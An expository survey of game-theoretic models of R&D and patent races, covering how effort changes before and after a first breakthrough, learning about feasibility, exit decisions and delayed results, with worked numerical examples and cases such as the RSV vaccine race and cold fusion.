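# Effort in Innovation Races Before and After the First Breakthrough

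## Random discovery times, effort and continuation payoffs

An innovation race is a contest in which several firms, laboratories or researchers pursue the same discovery and the first to make it earns more than the others. The prize is often a patent, a temporary right to keep others from using the invention. Money and skill make an early discovery more likely, but its timing also depends partly on chance, so each competitor has to decide how hard to work without knowing when a discovery will come. Since the late 1970s economists have analysed such races with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Much of this work studies how effort changes while a race goes on without a discovery, and how it changes again once somebody has made one.

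Scientists had spent 60 years looking for a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which can kill infants and older people, when the American drug regulator, the FDA, approved GSK's Arexvy in May 2023 (Ring, 2023, *First RSV vaccine caps 60-year search to stem pervasive lung illness*). Five weeks earlier, Johnson & Johnson had announced that it was leaving the race and stopping its final-stage trial (*Janssen Provides Portfolio Update*, 2023). An earlier trial of its vaccine had found 80% protection against severe infection (NBC Washington), but the company was about a year behind GSK and Pfizer in reporting final-stage results. Scrip (2023), a pharmaceutical trade publication, attributed the withdrawal to the likelihood that both rivals would reach the market first. Pfizer, only weeks behind GSK, carried on and won approval for the same age group (pharmaphorum, *After FDA nod,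 Pfizer joins GSK in RSV vaccine market*).

A rival's advance can also make a competitor work harder. When Celera Genomics set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project, the Project moved its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 and sped up sharply during 1999. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, cites this as a reaction that earlier race models could not explain.

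Suppose two laboratories are seeking the same vaccine, and after a year neither has found it. Should each now work harder, less hard or just as hard as before? If one later succeeds, should the other stop, carry on or speed up?

### Hazard rates and waiting times

Race models usually describe random discovery times with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If a laboratory has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year and has not yet succeeded, its chance of succeeding in the next day is about 0.5/365, or 0.14%. A hazard rate can exceed one because it is not the probability of success within a year. A constant rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months.

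Effort raises the hazard rate. Write a for a laboratory's effort, say its number of scientists or its yearly spending, and λ for the arrival rate per unit of effort, so that the hazard rate is λa. If it stays constant, the waiting time T follows the exponential distribution. The chance of still having no success after t years is then

P(T > t) = e^(−λat)

and the mean wait is 1/(λa).

With λa = 0.5, the mean wait is two years, and the chance of success within the first year is 1 − e^(−0.5), about 39%. The laboratory therefore has a 61% chance of going one year without success and a 37% chance of going two. If the first year fails, the chance that the second also fails is 37/61, which is again about 61%. So the second year offers the same 39% chance of success as the first, and the mean remaining wait is still two years. The same would be true after a decade of failure. Mathematicians call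 this property memorylessness. Rolling a die for a six has the same property, since failed rolls don't make a six more likely on the next roll.

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, defends the exponential form as a description of deep ignorance, because with no success to date, each addition to knowledge is as likely as any other to be the one that works. This assumption implies that a laboratory with ten years of experiments behind it is no nearer to the vaccine than one that opened this morning, if the two now work equally hard. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, object that such a contest is hardly a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead.

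When several laboratories work independently, their hazard rates add up. If A is total effort, the first success arrives at rate λA, so two laboratories with a rate of 0.5 per year each will produce the first success after one year on average. Each laboratory's chance of being first is a/A, its share of total effort.

### The value of a place in the race

A prize is worth less the later it arrives. With a discount rate r, a prize W that arrives in t years is worth e^(−rt)W today. At r = 0.1, a prize of 100 million dollars two years away is worth about 82 million. Because the arrival date is random, a laboratory averages over all possible dates and subtracts the costs it will pay in the meantime. The result is its continuation payoff V, the expected discounted payoff from the present moment on, given the state of the race.

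Doraszelski reads V as the price of an asset. Somebody who owned the laboratory's place in the race could sell it for V and earn interest of rV a year on the money. Holding on to the place has to bring the same return. That return consists of the running cost, plus the chance of a gain times its size, minus the chance of a loss times its size:

rV = −c(a) + λa(W − V) − λ(A − a)(V − L)

Here c(a) is the yearly cost of effort, A − a is the rivals' total effort, and L is a laboratory's remaining payoff after a rival wins. Under a winner-takes-all rule, L is zero.

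The asset equation follows from what can happen in a very short interval dt. The laboratory pays c(a)dt. With probability λa dt it succeeds and its value changes from V to W; with probability λ(A − a)dt a rival succeeds and its value changes from V to L. Otherwise the race continues and the laboratory keeps V, worth V(1 − r dt) after discounting. Setting V equal to the expected value of these outcomes minus the cost, and dropping terms of order (dt)², gives the equation.

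An example with W = 100, r = 0.1, a running cost of 10 a year and a fixed hazard rate of 0.5 shows how much the payoffs after the breakthrough matter.

| Situation | V | Gain from winning, W − V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rival | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| One equal rival, loser gets 0 | 36.4 | 63.6 |
| One equal rival, loser gets 30 | 50 | 50 |

The first two values come from the formulas (λaW − c)/(r + λa) and (λaW − c)/(r + 2λa), which Fudenberg and colleagues use for the last stage of a two-stage race. A rival lowers the value of being in the race and so raises what a laboratory gains by ending it. A consolation payoff for the loser raises the value of being in the race and so lowers that gain.

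The gain from winning governs the choice of effort. One more unit of effort adds λ to the hazard rate, and a success is worth W − V more than carrying on. When effort is free to vary, a laboratory therefore adds to it until the last unit costs as much as it brings:

c′(a) = λ(W − V)

W and L can represent more than cash prizes. If the first breakthrough is only a step towards a finished product, W is the continuation payoff of the leader, the firm that has made that step, and L is the follower's. For Pfizer in May 2023, the equivalent of L was the expected profit from selling the second RSV vaccine. Johnson & Johnson faced the prospect of selling a later one.

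This form of the asset equation assumes that V is constant until someone succeeds. If another variable that affects V changes in the meantime, the return includes an additional term for the resulting rate of change in V. In Doraszelski's model, each firm's knowledge changes over time, and effort has a further reward because it adds to the firm's own knowledge.

### Best replies and Markov perfect equilibrium

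A laboratory's best reply is a plan that maximizes its expected payoff given the other laboratories' plans. The plans form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the others, so no laboratory gains by changing only its own plan.

In a race that unfolds over time, this is a weak requirement because a plan may contain an empty threat. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two firms that would both lose money if both stayed in until the discovery. If one firm could bind itself to continue no matter what, the other would do best to leave, even if it had more experience. Without a binding commitment, a less experienced firm's plan to continue is not credible, because it would rather quit if its rival stayed in.

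Markov perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. Effort depends only on the current state (a belief, a stock, a position) and is a best reply in every state, including states that the race may never reach. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, connect the concept with the maxim that "bygones are bygones". A laboratory that has spent 300 million dollars on a vaccine should behave like one that has spent 30 million, unless the spending has changed either one's prospects. The state therefore differs from model to model. Doraszelski uses the knowledge of both firms, while Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, use a belief.

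The restriction makes models easier to solve and often removes many other equilibria. It also rules out some plausible behaviour, such as an understanding between two laboratories that each will work hard only as long as the other has always done so. Maskin and Tirole discuss a different worry, raised by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. A bargainer whose strategy is always to ask for half might ask for 60% seventeen times in a row, and the other side would still have to expect a demand for half the next time. Maskin and Tirole answer that this example is really about people who are unsure of each other's preferences, and that the concept should then include beliefs that change with what people do. Their answer also applies to races in which laboratories cannot see each other's work, so the state has to include what each laboratory believes about the others.

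### Four ways in which the date can matter

A year without success affects effort in a Markov perfect equilibrium only if it changes the state. It can do so by changing the belief that the project is feasible, the belief that a rival has already succeeded, the stock of progress, or the time left before a deadline.

During the long search for an RSV vaccine, nobody could be sure that a good one was possible. Let q be the belief that the project is feasible, and suppose that the two laboratories start at q = 50%, each with a hazard rate of 0.5 per year if the vaccine is possible and zero if it is not. The chance that both fail for a year is 37% if the vaccine is possible and 100% if it is not. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then puts q at 27% after a year of failure. A success at either laboratory raises q to 100%. Keller and colleagues give the example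 of health authorities trying out a new drug, who all become more pessimistic while no patient is cured and become certain that the drug works after the first cure.

That calculation assumes that a laboratory which succeeds announces it. If it can hide the success, its rival must estimate the probability m that it has already succeeded. If a competitor works at a hazard rate of 0.5 and would hide any success, m reaches 39% after one year and 63% after two. The competitor's silence is also no longer evidence against feasibility, so only a laboratory's own failures lower q.

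Progress may also accumulate. Doraszelski writes the hazard rate as λa + γz^ψ, where z is the firm's stock of knowledge, γ measures how much past effort still helps, and ψ determines whether each addition to the stock raises the hazard rate by more or less than the one before. With γ = 0 the model is memoryless. The stock can shrink, for instance when experienced staff leave. In his laboratory example, researchers grow bacterial cultures that take time to yield results, so z is the number of experiments still in progress, and work from earlier months can produce a discovery today.

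Even when the hazard rate is constant, the chance of success before a deadline falls as the deadline approaches. At a rate of 0.5 a year, a laboratory has a 78% chance of success with three years left, 39% with one year and 12% with three months. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) analyses a patent race in which innovations that arrive after a fixed date earn nothing, and *Chasing Contests* (2024) follows a leader and a chaser up to a common end date. Reinganum's model also has a final date, which she calls Doomsday. She suggests that it may also be when firms that have not succeeded conclude that the innovation is infeasible.

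### Patent races and experimentation games

The models come from two lines of work. *Tournaments with a Standard* traces the literature on patent races to Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and to a 1980 article by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated Loury's model. In these early games each firm chose its investment once. Separate studies by Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz let a firm plan its spending over time but did not treat its rivals as strategic players. Reinganum combined the two approaches. More recently, in *Distributional Competition* (2026), firms in a winner-takes-all race choose a probability distribution over breakthrough dates, including the possibility that no breakthrough happens.

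Research on strategic experimentation began with Bolton and Harris's *Strategic Experimentation* (1999). They extended the two-armed bandit problem, in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options and learns about them by trying them, to several people who also learn from each other's trials. Keller and colleagues added exponential arrival times, so that news comes as a sudden breakthrough. A rival's success in these games gives everybody useful information, whereas in a patent race it takes the prize away. Keller and Rady (2010) give corporate research, consumers testing a new product, and academics writing a joint paper as examples. In 1997, David Malueg and Shunichi Tsutsui had already modeled a patent race in which firms learn whether success is possible. Keller and colleagues point out that beliefs change in that model just as they do in their own, though the strategic interaction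 is entirely different.

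## The basic race: why elapsed time does not matter

Two identical laboratories compete to make one discovery, and the first to make it wins the whole prize W. To keep the formulas short, we measure effort a by the hazard rate it produces. This sets λ = 1, so a laboratory working at a = 0.5 has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year. The yearly cost c(a) rises at an increasing rate with effort because good ideas and good researchers are scarce. Both laboratories stop spending as soon as either succeeds.

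If one works at a and the other at b, the asset equation with nothing for the loser becomes rV = −c(a) + a(W − V) − bV, which gives

V = (aW − c(a))/(r + a + b)

The top of the fraction is the laboratory's expected net earnings per year of racing. The bottom adds the interest rate to the chance per year that the race ends. Each laboratory picks the effort that makes V as large as possible, taking b as given, and the best choice satisfies the rule from the previous section. Since the laboratories are identical, they end up at the same effort:

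V = (aW − c(a))/(r + 2a)

c′(a) = W − V

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) uses this pair of equations for the last stage of a longer race and credits the underlying model to Lee and Wilde.

Neither equation includes the date. After a year without success, the prize, the cost of effort and the interest rate are unchanged, and because the time to success is exponentially distributed, so are each laboratory's chances. The laboratories therefore face the same race as on the first day, and the same effort is still best. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, states that if the success rate depends only on current spending and the payoff to innovating is constant, a firm's best R&D spending doesn't change with time until somebody succeeds.

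### A worked example

Let c(a) = a²/2, W = 1 and r = 0.1. The marginal cost of effort is then a, so a = 1 − V. Substituting this into the formula for V gives 1.5a² − 0.9a − 0.1 = 0, whose positive solution is a = 0.70. The value of being in the race is V = 0.30.

At that effort, each laboratory spends 0.24 a year. There is a 25% chance that neither succeeds in the first year and a 1.5% chance that neither succeeds within three years. After three years without success, each has spent 0.73, more than twice the 0.30 that its place in the race was worth at the start. Continuing is still worth 0.30, and each laboratory still works at an effort of 0.70.

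To judge that effort, we can compare it with the common effort the laboratories would choose if they agreed to maximize their joint profit, and with the effort one laboratory would choose if it had no rivals.

| | Effort of each | Value to each | Combined value | Mean wait (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two rivals | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Two laboratories maximizing joint profit | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 1.85 |
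| One laboratory alone | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.79 |

The rivals work more than two and a half times as hard as they would under a binding agreement. Together they earn less than a single laboratory would.

### Why a rival's effort raises one's own

When a rival works harder, V falls, which raises the gain from winning, so the laboratory raises its own effort. With the numbers above, a laboratory chooses an effort of 0.36 if its rival does nothing, 0.57 if its rival chooses 0.27, and 0.70 if its rival chooses 0.70. The equilibrium is therefore for both to choose 0.70.

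An agreement to keep effort at 0.27 would therefore not hold without enforcement. If one laboratory kept to the agreement, the other could raise its own value from 0.36 to 0.43 by increasing its effort to 0.57, which would reduce the first laboratory's value to 0.25.

Grossman and Shapiro show that a laboratory raises its effort in response to greater rival effort exactly when the rival's success would lower its own payoff. A consolation payoff L for the loser weakens this response. In the example, raising L from 0 to 0.3 reduces equilibrium effort from 0.70 to 0.53. At L = 0.64, the value of a laboratory working alone, the rival's success no longer affects a laboratory's payoff, so each chooses 0.36, as it would without a competitor.

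A rival's effort makes the race less valuable but never gives a firm reason to leave, because it appears only in the denominator of V and so can't change V's sign. Grossman and Shapiro add a fixed yearly cost of staying active and find that a firm stays in, whatever its rival does, if W exceeds the minimum of c(a)/a, the cost per unit of hazard rate. Johnson & Johnson's withdrawal from the RSV race is therefore hard to explain with this model, in which no firm can be behind. The multistage races covered later allow a firm to fall behind.

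### Over-investment and duplication

When a laboratory succeeds, it gains W − V and its rival loses V, so their joint gain is only W − 2V. Somebody running both laboratories would set marginal cost equal to this joint gain, which in the example is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. Each rival ignores the other's loss and so works harder than would be best for the two together.

Society benefits from the extra effort because the discovery comes sooner. Compared with the joint optimum, competition raises the expected discounted value of the prize from 0.84 to 0.93, but it also raises the expected discounted cost from 0.11 to 0.32. With interest at 10% and a mean wait already under two years at the joint optimum, the earlier discovery isn't worth the added cost.

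This makes competition wasteful for the firms, and Grossman and Shapiro note that it is also wasteful for society if the winner's prize equals the social benefit of the discovery. That is a strong condition, since Gilbert reports that studies find a higher social than private return to R&D. In the example, an effort of 0.70 at each laboratory would be right for society if the discovery were worth about 5.5 times the prize. A vaccine might well be worth that much, but a slightly altered version of an existing drug probably would not. The model can't show which case is typical, because the gap between prize and benefit is an input.

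### What happens when more rivals join

Loury and Lee and Wilde disagree about this, and the reason is when the laboratories pay. Loury's laboratories each pay once, at the start, for a hazard rate that lasts until somebody wins. Lee and Wilde's pay a fixed sum F at the start and then a running cost that stops with the first success. If b is now the total effort of all rivals, the two payoffs are

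Loury: aW/(r + a + b) − c(a)

Lee and Wilde: (aW − c(a))/(r + a + b) − F

More rivals make b larger. In Loury's formula, this lowers the expected prize but not the cost, so an extra unit of effort adds less to the expected prize for the same money. In Lee and Wilde's formula, it lowers both the expected prize and the cost, because a shorter race costs less. The fixed sum F affects whether a laboratory enters the race but not how hard it works after entering.

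The table uses the example's numbers, with a²/2 as either a yearly cost or a single payment, and F = 0.

| Laboratories | Effort of each, yearly cost | Mean wait (years) | Effort of each, single payment | Mean wait (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

In both models, a more crowded race finishes earlier on average, but the models differ on whether each competitor works harder. In Loury's model, effort per laboratory starts to fall when a third laboratory joins. In the example, a single laboratory would choose 0.40, less than each of two would, because a laboratory responds to competition by raising its effort as long as its own hazard rate exceeds its rivals' total plus the interest rate. With two or more equal laboratories, no laboratory's hazard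 rate can exceed that sum, so each additional rival lowers effort.

Lee and Wilde list four of Loury's conclusions and trace two of them to the single payment. One is the decline in effort per firm. The other concerns industries in which R&D at first becomes more efficient as a laboratory grows. In Loury's model, firms enter these industries until expected profit is zero, and each is then too small to use its capacity fully. The remaining two conclusions still hold after the change in costs. For a given number of firms, each invests more than is socially optimal, and where R&D has these initial economies of scale, free entry brings in too many firms.

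Which version fits better depends on the industry. Reinganum prefers the running cost, arguing that firms can and would stop work once a rival held a perfect patent. A clinical trial fits the running cost up to a point, while a factory built in advance is closer to Loury's single payment.

In Reinganum's model, which has running costs, adding rivals raises each firm's effort when patents are perfect, as in Lee and Wilde's. When rivals can copy the discovery, adding rivals can have the opposite effect. In one of her examples, imitation is free and immediate, and each of n firms earns 4/(n + 1)² of what a monopolist would. Each of two firms then gets 44% of the monopoly value, and each of three gets 25%. Because the prize shrinks so fast, every additional rival lowers each firm's effort. Firms still make some effort, even though an imitator earns as much as the inventor, because none can be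 sure that a rival will succeed in time.

### Commitment and reaction

The equations above assume that laboratories choose effort as they go. Laboratories could instead fix a schedule of spending on the first day and stick to it. In most games that unfold over time, the two assumptions lead to different equilibria. A player who knows that rivals will react to what has happened can try to influence them, for example by building an early lead to discourage them. This doesn't work on rivals who have fixed their schedules.

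*Dynamic games of innovation* (Reinganum, 1981) examines races in which research findings are open to everyone. In Reinganum's 1982 article, findings are private, each firm's knowledge z is the sum of its past effort, and a strategy may depend on the date and on every firm's z. She proves that the equilibrium is unique and that equilibrium effort depends only on the date, so each firm makes the same effort as it would if it had to commit to a plan in advance.

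The reason is again the exponential distribution. Past efforts enter the value of the game only through e^(−λΣz), the chance that nobody has succeeded yet. A firm deciding how hard to work today already knows that nobody has, so the term cancels and the stocks of knowledge do not affect its choice. A firm with a lead in knowledge therefore has no advantage, and its rivals do not respond to the lead. Reinganum warns that the result will not carry over to other distributions, and it does fail once accumulated knowledge raises the current chance of success.

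However, effort in her model rises until the final date. Her prize has a fixed present value, so in current money it grows at the rate of interest while the cost of a given effort stays the same. The final date also raises effort, because as it approaches, the value of staying in the race falls to zero and the gain from winning rises towards the full prize. For two firms with W = 1 and a negligible interest rate, her formula gives an effort of 0.67 long before the end, 0.70 with two years left, 0.76 with one year left, 0.84 with six months left and 1 at the last moment. The rule c′(a) = λ(W − V) holds throughout. Constant effort therefore requires a constant prize and no deadline as well as a memoryless search.

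### Choosing the whole distribution

In every model so far, a laboratory chooses only a rate of effort, which determines its hazard rate. In Mark Whitmeyer's *Distributional Competition*, first posted in January 2026, a firm can choose any probability distribution over breakthrough dates, such as a large chance in the third year and almost none before, or an even spread over a decade. The cost depends on the whole distribution, and the firm pays it even if a rival wins, so in this respect the model is closer to Loury's than to Lee and Wilde's. Raising the chance of success by an early date also raises the chance of success by every later date, and the firm pays for each of those gains.

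Whitmeyer compares the symmetric equilibrium with the choice of a planner who gives all firms the same distribution and values the discovery at the size of the prize. For any date, a given firm is at least as likely to have succeeded by then in equilibrium as under the planner. Breakthroughs therefore arrive too early across the whole distribution, not only on average.

The difference arises because a firm counts the full prize whenever it is first, while the planner subtracts what the other firms would have delivered a little later. In the two-laboratory example, a rival working at 0.70 would eventually make a discovery worth 0.87 in today's terms. A success today is therefore worth 1 to the laboratory that makes it, but brings society only 0.13 more than waiting for the rival would.

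Under Whitmeyer's assumptions, a firm that has already brought its chances of discovery forward finds it more costly to bring them further forward. These rising costs moderate the acceleration but do not reverse it. The proof does not assume a constant hazard rate, so over-investment, unlike constant effort, does not depend on memoryless search. It does depend on the loser getting nothing and on the planner valuing the discovery no more than the winner does.

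## Races for a project that may be impossible

In the basic race, a year of failure changes nothing because everyone knows that the discovery is possible. Laboratories often don't know whether it is. In 1989, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann at the University of Utah announced that they had produced energy by nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, and most failed. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* describes how research on cold fusion then tapered off to a low, steady level. Cheap energy was as valuable as before, but most scientists no longer believed this method could provide it.

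Let q again be the belief that the project is feasible, and suppose that the laboratories together make effort A for a short time dt. The chance that nobody succeeds is 1 − λA dt if the project is feasible and 1 if it is not. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

q + dq = q(1 − λA dt)/(1 − qλA dt)

After subtracting q and dropping terms of order (dt)², Keller and colleagues obtain

dq = −λA q(1 − q) dt

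The formula is simpler in terms of the odds, q/(1 − q). If Z is the total effort of all laboratories so far, the odds are now their starting value times e^(−λZ). The date matters only through total effort, so one year of failure at ten laboratories lowers the odds as much as ten years at one. This assumes that the laboratories can see each other's effort, that they announce any success, and that the project is feasible for all of them or for none.

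### When to give up

Suppose each firm can make at most one unit of effort a year, each unit costs c, and the winner takes the whole prize W. In a short time dt, a firm at full effort wins with probability qλ dt and pays c dt. It makes an expected profit as long as qλW exceeds c, so it stops when

qλW = c

A firm has no reason to work at a loss here, because it can't learn anything useful by doing so. Only a success would prove the project feasible, and a success ends the race. A failure makes the next attempt look worse. The interest rate doesn't affect the cutoff, because the cost and the chance of winning arise at the same moment. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) uses the same condition and traces this kind of race to a 1991 article by Choi, who applied it to a project with several stages.

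If λ = 0.2, W = 20, c = 1 and the prior belief is 0.5, the cutoff belief is 1/(0.2 × 20) = 0.25. The odds that the project is feasible must fall from 1 to 1/3, which takes ln 3/0.2, or about 5.5 units of effort. One firm reaches the cutoff after 5.5 years and two firms after about 2.7. The firms abandon a feasible project with probability one third, because that is the chance that all of this effort fails. They can't tell which of their abandoned projects are feasible, but one in four is, as the cutoff belief implies.

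Firms search much longer if they start out more optimistic. With a prior of 0.8, they would put in 12.4 units of effort before stopping and would abandon only one feasible project in twelve.

Rivals don't change the cutoff. The search can be treated as a sequence of units of effort, where firms undertake each unit only if all the earlier ones have failed. A unit's expected profit depends on q, which depends only on how many units came before it. In the example, the first 5.5 units are profitable and any others lose money. A second firm changes who undertakes each unit and how soon, but not which units are profitable. Each firm wants to undertake the profitable units before its rival does, and neither has a reason to undertake the others.

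A planner who values the discovery at W faces the same sequence and stops at the same belief. The planner would also have both firms work at full effort until that point, because a profit is worth more the sooner it comes. The wasteful hurry of the basic race disappears because the cost is now linear. A unit of effort costs 1 however fast the firms work, and the first success stops all spending. With interest at 10%, a place in the race is worth 1.92 at the start to a firm working alone, and two firms' places are worth 2.08 together.

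If the discovery is worth more to society than the prize, the firms stop too early. Suppose it is worth 40 to society but 20 to the winner. The planner would continue until q falls to 0.125, which takes 9.7 units of effort, and would abandon only one feasible project in seven.

The example also assumes that a feasible project has a known arrival rate. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, allow the rate to be uncertain, and their firms leave when the prize times the expected rate falls to the running cost. If the rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, the same as the example's initial expected rate (0.5 × 0.2), then the mean after Z units without success is 1/(10 + Z). The firms now stop after 10 units instead of 5.5, because failure makes a high rate unlikely but leaves a low one possible.

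### Effort that falls before exit

With a linear cost, firms work at full effort until they leave the race. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, let firms choose how intensively to work. As time passes without success, the firms become more pessimistic, reduce their R&D investment and may leave.

Hussain's paper extends this model, with a cost of a²/2 for each firm. Without discounting, the effort of each of n firms is

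a = q × λW × 2(n − 1)/(2n − 1)

The part after q is a firm's effort when everybody knows that the project is feasible. When firms are uncertain, this effort is multiplied by q, the belief that the project is feasible, so a firm that thinks the project is half as likely to be feasible works half as hard. For two firms with λ = W = 1 and q = 1, the formula gives an effort of 0.67, the same as in Reinganum's race long before its final date.

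More rivals raise effort at any given belief, but they also make the belief fall faster. With λ = W = 1 and a prior of 0.5, the formula gives these efforts:

| Years without success | Effort of each of 2 firms | Effort of each of 10 firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Malueg and Tsutsui conclude that investment paths can't be clearly ranked by the number of firms. Hussain warns that statistical studies may find that competition increases R&D early in a race and reduces it later. A study that compares industries without knowing how long each race has lasted could find either effect.

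Under this formula, firms never leave, because the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing. According to Hussain, firms leave at a finite date in Malueg and Tsutsui's model because they also pay a fixed cost f for each year they stay active. A firm leaves when its highest possible yearly profit falls to zero, which happens when (qλW)²/2 = f. With λ = W = 1 and f = 0.02, the cutoff is q = 0.2. The number of rivals again does not affect the cutoff.

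With discounting, Hussain finds that effort settles at r/(nλ) instead of falling towards zero, and suggests that this may explain why cold fusion research persists. This result requires the prize to grow at the interest rate, as in Reinganum's race, so that in the long run it grows as fast as the odds fall. If the prize were constant in current money, effort would fall towards zero. Disagreement is a simpler explanation for cold fusion, since a few scientists, such as Peter Hagelstein at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, never accepted that the original finding was an error.

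### Choosing between a known and a new method

A firm that gives up on a new method may still pursue the same discovery with an older one. Das and Klein (2024), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, study two firms that each choose between an established method, with a known arrival rate λ₀, and an innovative one that is faster if it works but may never work. Their 2020 working paper gives the example of searching for a drug against the plaques that build up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. The existing drug donepezil, which raises the level of a chemical messenger, seems to have some effect on the plaques, so the established method is to look for a better drug of that kind. The innovative method is to target the plaques directly.

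Neither method has a direct cost, but a firm that tries the new one gives up the chance of succeeding with the old one. Two equally able firms therefore switch to the old method when qλ₁ = λ₀, where q is the probability they assign to the new method being workable, λ₁ is each firm's arrival rate with the new method if it is workable, and λ₀ is the arrival rate with the old method. The prize does not affect this condition because it is the same whichever method produces the discovery. A cartel, meaning firms that act together to maximize their joint profit, would switch at the same belief. This holds for any strength of patent protection, which Das and Klein measure by the winner's share of the total payoff, from one half (no protection) to everything (winner takes all).

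The equivalence no longer holds when one firm is better at using the new method. The weaker firm's failures make both firms more pessimistic about the new method, so the stronger firm abandons it sooner. A cartel would rather leave those attempts to the stronger firm, so it moves the weaker firm to the old method while the new one still offers that firm a better chance of success. In equilibrium, a weaker firm that gains from being first stays with the new method longer than the cartel would want.

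For illustration, take an arrival rate of 0.1 for the old method, rates of 0.4 and 0.2 for the two firms if the new method works, and interest at 10%. The stronger firm always switches at q = 0.25. The weaker firm has the same chance of success with either method at q = 0.5, but the formulas give the following cutoffs for it:

| Winner's share of the payoff | Belief at which the weaker firm switches |
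| --- | --- |
| One half | 0.72 |
| Two thirds | 0.50 |
| Everything | 0.44 |

If the winner's share is one half, the two firms behave like the cartel. If the winner takes everything, the weaker firm stays with the new method even when the old one offers it a better chance of success, because its failures discourage the stronger firm. The expected wait for the discovery is shortest between these extremes, when the winner's share is (r + λ₀)/(r + 2λ₀), here two thirds, because the weaker firm then uses the method with the higher chance of success.

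Das and Klein offer this effect as a possible reason why pharmaceutical R&D became less productive between 1990 and 2010 while investment moved into riskier areas. An international agreement strengthened drug patents in the same period. The timing is consistent with their explanation but doesn't rule out others. The model also produces the effect only if the firms differ in ability.

The result also requires that the firms compete for the same discovery whichever method they use. Das and Klein contrast it with a model by Besanko and Wu, in which the alternative to the risky project is a different project with a known payoff. In that model, even identical firms pursue the risky project for too long when one firm's success hurts the other.

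### When firms start with different information

In the models so far, all firms hold the same belief. In Moscarini and Squintani's race, each of two firms receives a private signal about the project before starting, and afterwards sees only whether its rival is still active. Exit is permanent. A firm that sees its rival continue can infer that the rival's signal was good enough to justify staying, but not how good it was. It therefore plans its own exit by averaging over all the signals that would have kept the rival in.

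When the rival leaves, the firm learns that the rival's signal was only just good enough to have kept it in until then. The firm suddenly becomes more pessimistic about the project, and if it was already close to leaving, it leaves at once and regrets not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. Their example is fifth-generation computers, massively parallel machines that competing Japanese, American and European teams began researching in the 1980s and abandoned in the early 1990s.

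If the signals were public, firms with different costs would leave at different times. In the earlier example, a firm with a cost of 1.5 instead of 1 would leave at q = 0.375, after 1.3 years, and its rival would continue alone for another 2.9 years. Moscarini and Squintani therefore propose testing for private information by checking whether dissimilar firms leave at nearly the same time. The test would need to rule out news that reached all firms at once, such as a published negative result.

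A firm with better private information can do worse than its rival. In Awaya and Krishna's model, an established firm has a more accurate signal than a startup. If the signal is bad, the established firm leaves early, because the startup's poor information isn't worth waiting for. The startup sees this exit and takes it into account, but stays in if its own signal was good. It therefore wins more often and expects a higher profit. If exits are hidden, the better-informed firm earns more.

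### Results that arrive late

All these races assume that a firm knows at once whether an attempt has succeeded. If results come in batches, rivals do affect the decision to continue. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) gives a two-period example in which two contestants split the prize if both succeed in the same period. If each has a 0.2 chance of success, a contestant who succeeds expects 0.9 of the prize, which would raise the cutoff in the earlier example from 0.25 to 0.28.

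A long delay has much larger effects. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) starts from the search for planets outside the solar system. A doctoral student choosing this topic in the early 1980s would have known that several teams were already looking and that any of them might soon succeed. By the time Didier Queloz chose it in 1992, another decade of failure had made such planets seem less likely to exist but had also discouraged many competitors. Queloz and Michel Mayor announced their discovery in 1995 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2019.

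In the model, investors arrive one after another, and each has a single chance to invest any part of one unit of money. The result of an investment arrives after a fixed lag Δ, and the first success to arrive wins the prize and ends the race. Until the first lag has passed, silence is not bad news, because no result is due yet. The belief then falls according to the effort made Δ years earlier:

dq = −λA(t − Δ) q(1 − q) dt

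But the longer investors keep investing, the more unfinished attempts there are, and any of them may beat a newcomer. If P is the total effort of the last Δ years, the probability that the project is feasible and none of these attempts succeeds is qe^(−λP). A newcomer can win only in that case, so investing is worthwhile if this probability exceeds ce^(rΔ)/(λW), which is the usual cutoff c/(λW) multiplied by e^(rΔ) to account for the wait.

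At first, investors put in everything they have, and P builds up until the probability reaches the cutoff. From then on, each investor puts in a fraction q of what the investor Δ years earlier put in.

Klein and colleagues work out a case with λ = 0.7, c = 0.2, W = 1, a lag of one year and almost no discounting, which gives a cutoff of about 0.29. With a prior of 0.4, full investment lasts just under half a year. It then stops because too many results are pending, although nobody has received bad news. Investment resumes after one year, when the first results are due. Investors put in 40% of their money, falling to 32%, and stop again half a year later. The third wave starts at only 13%. So some investors stay out in the first year, while later, more pessimistic ones invest. With a prior of 0.9, investment is full for 3.7 years and then declines without a break.

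An old failure makes the project look less feasible to a newcomer, but it also removes a competitor who might have won. The second effect is larger, so investment can recover while belief in the project's feasibility is falling.

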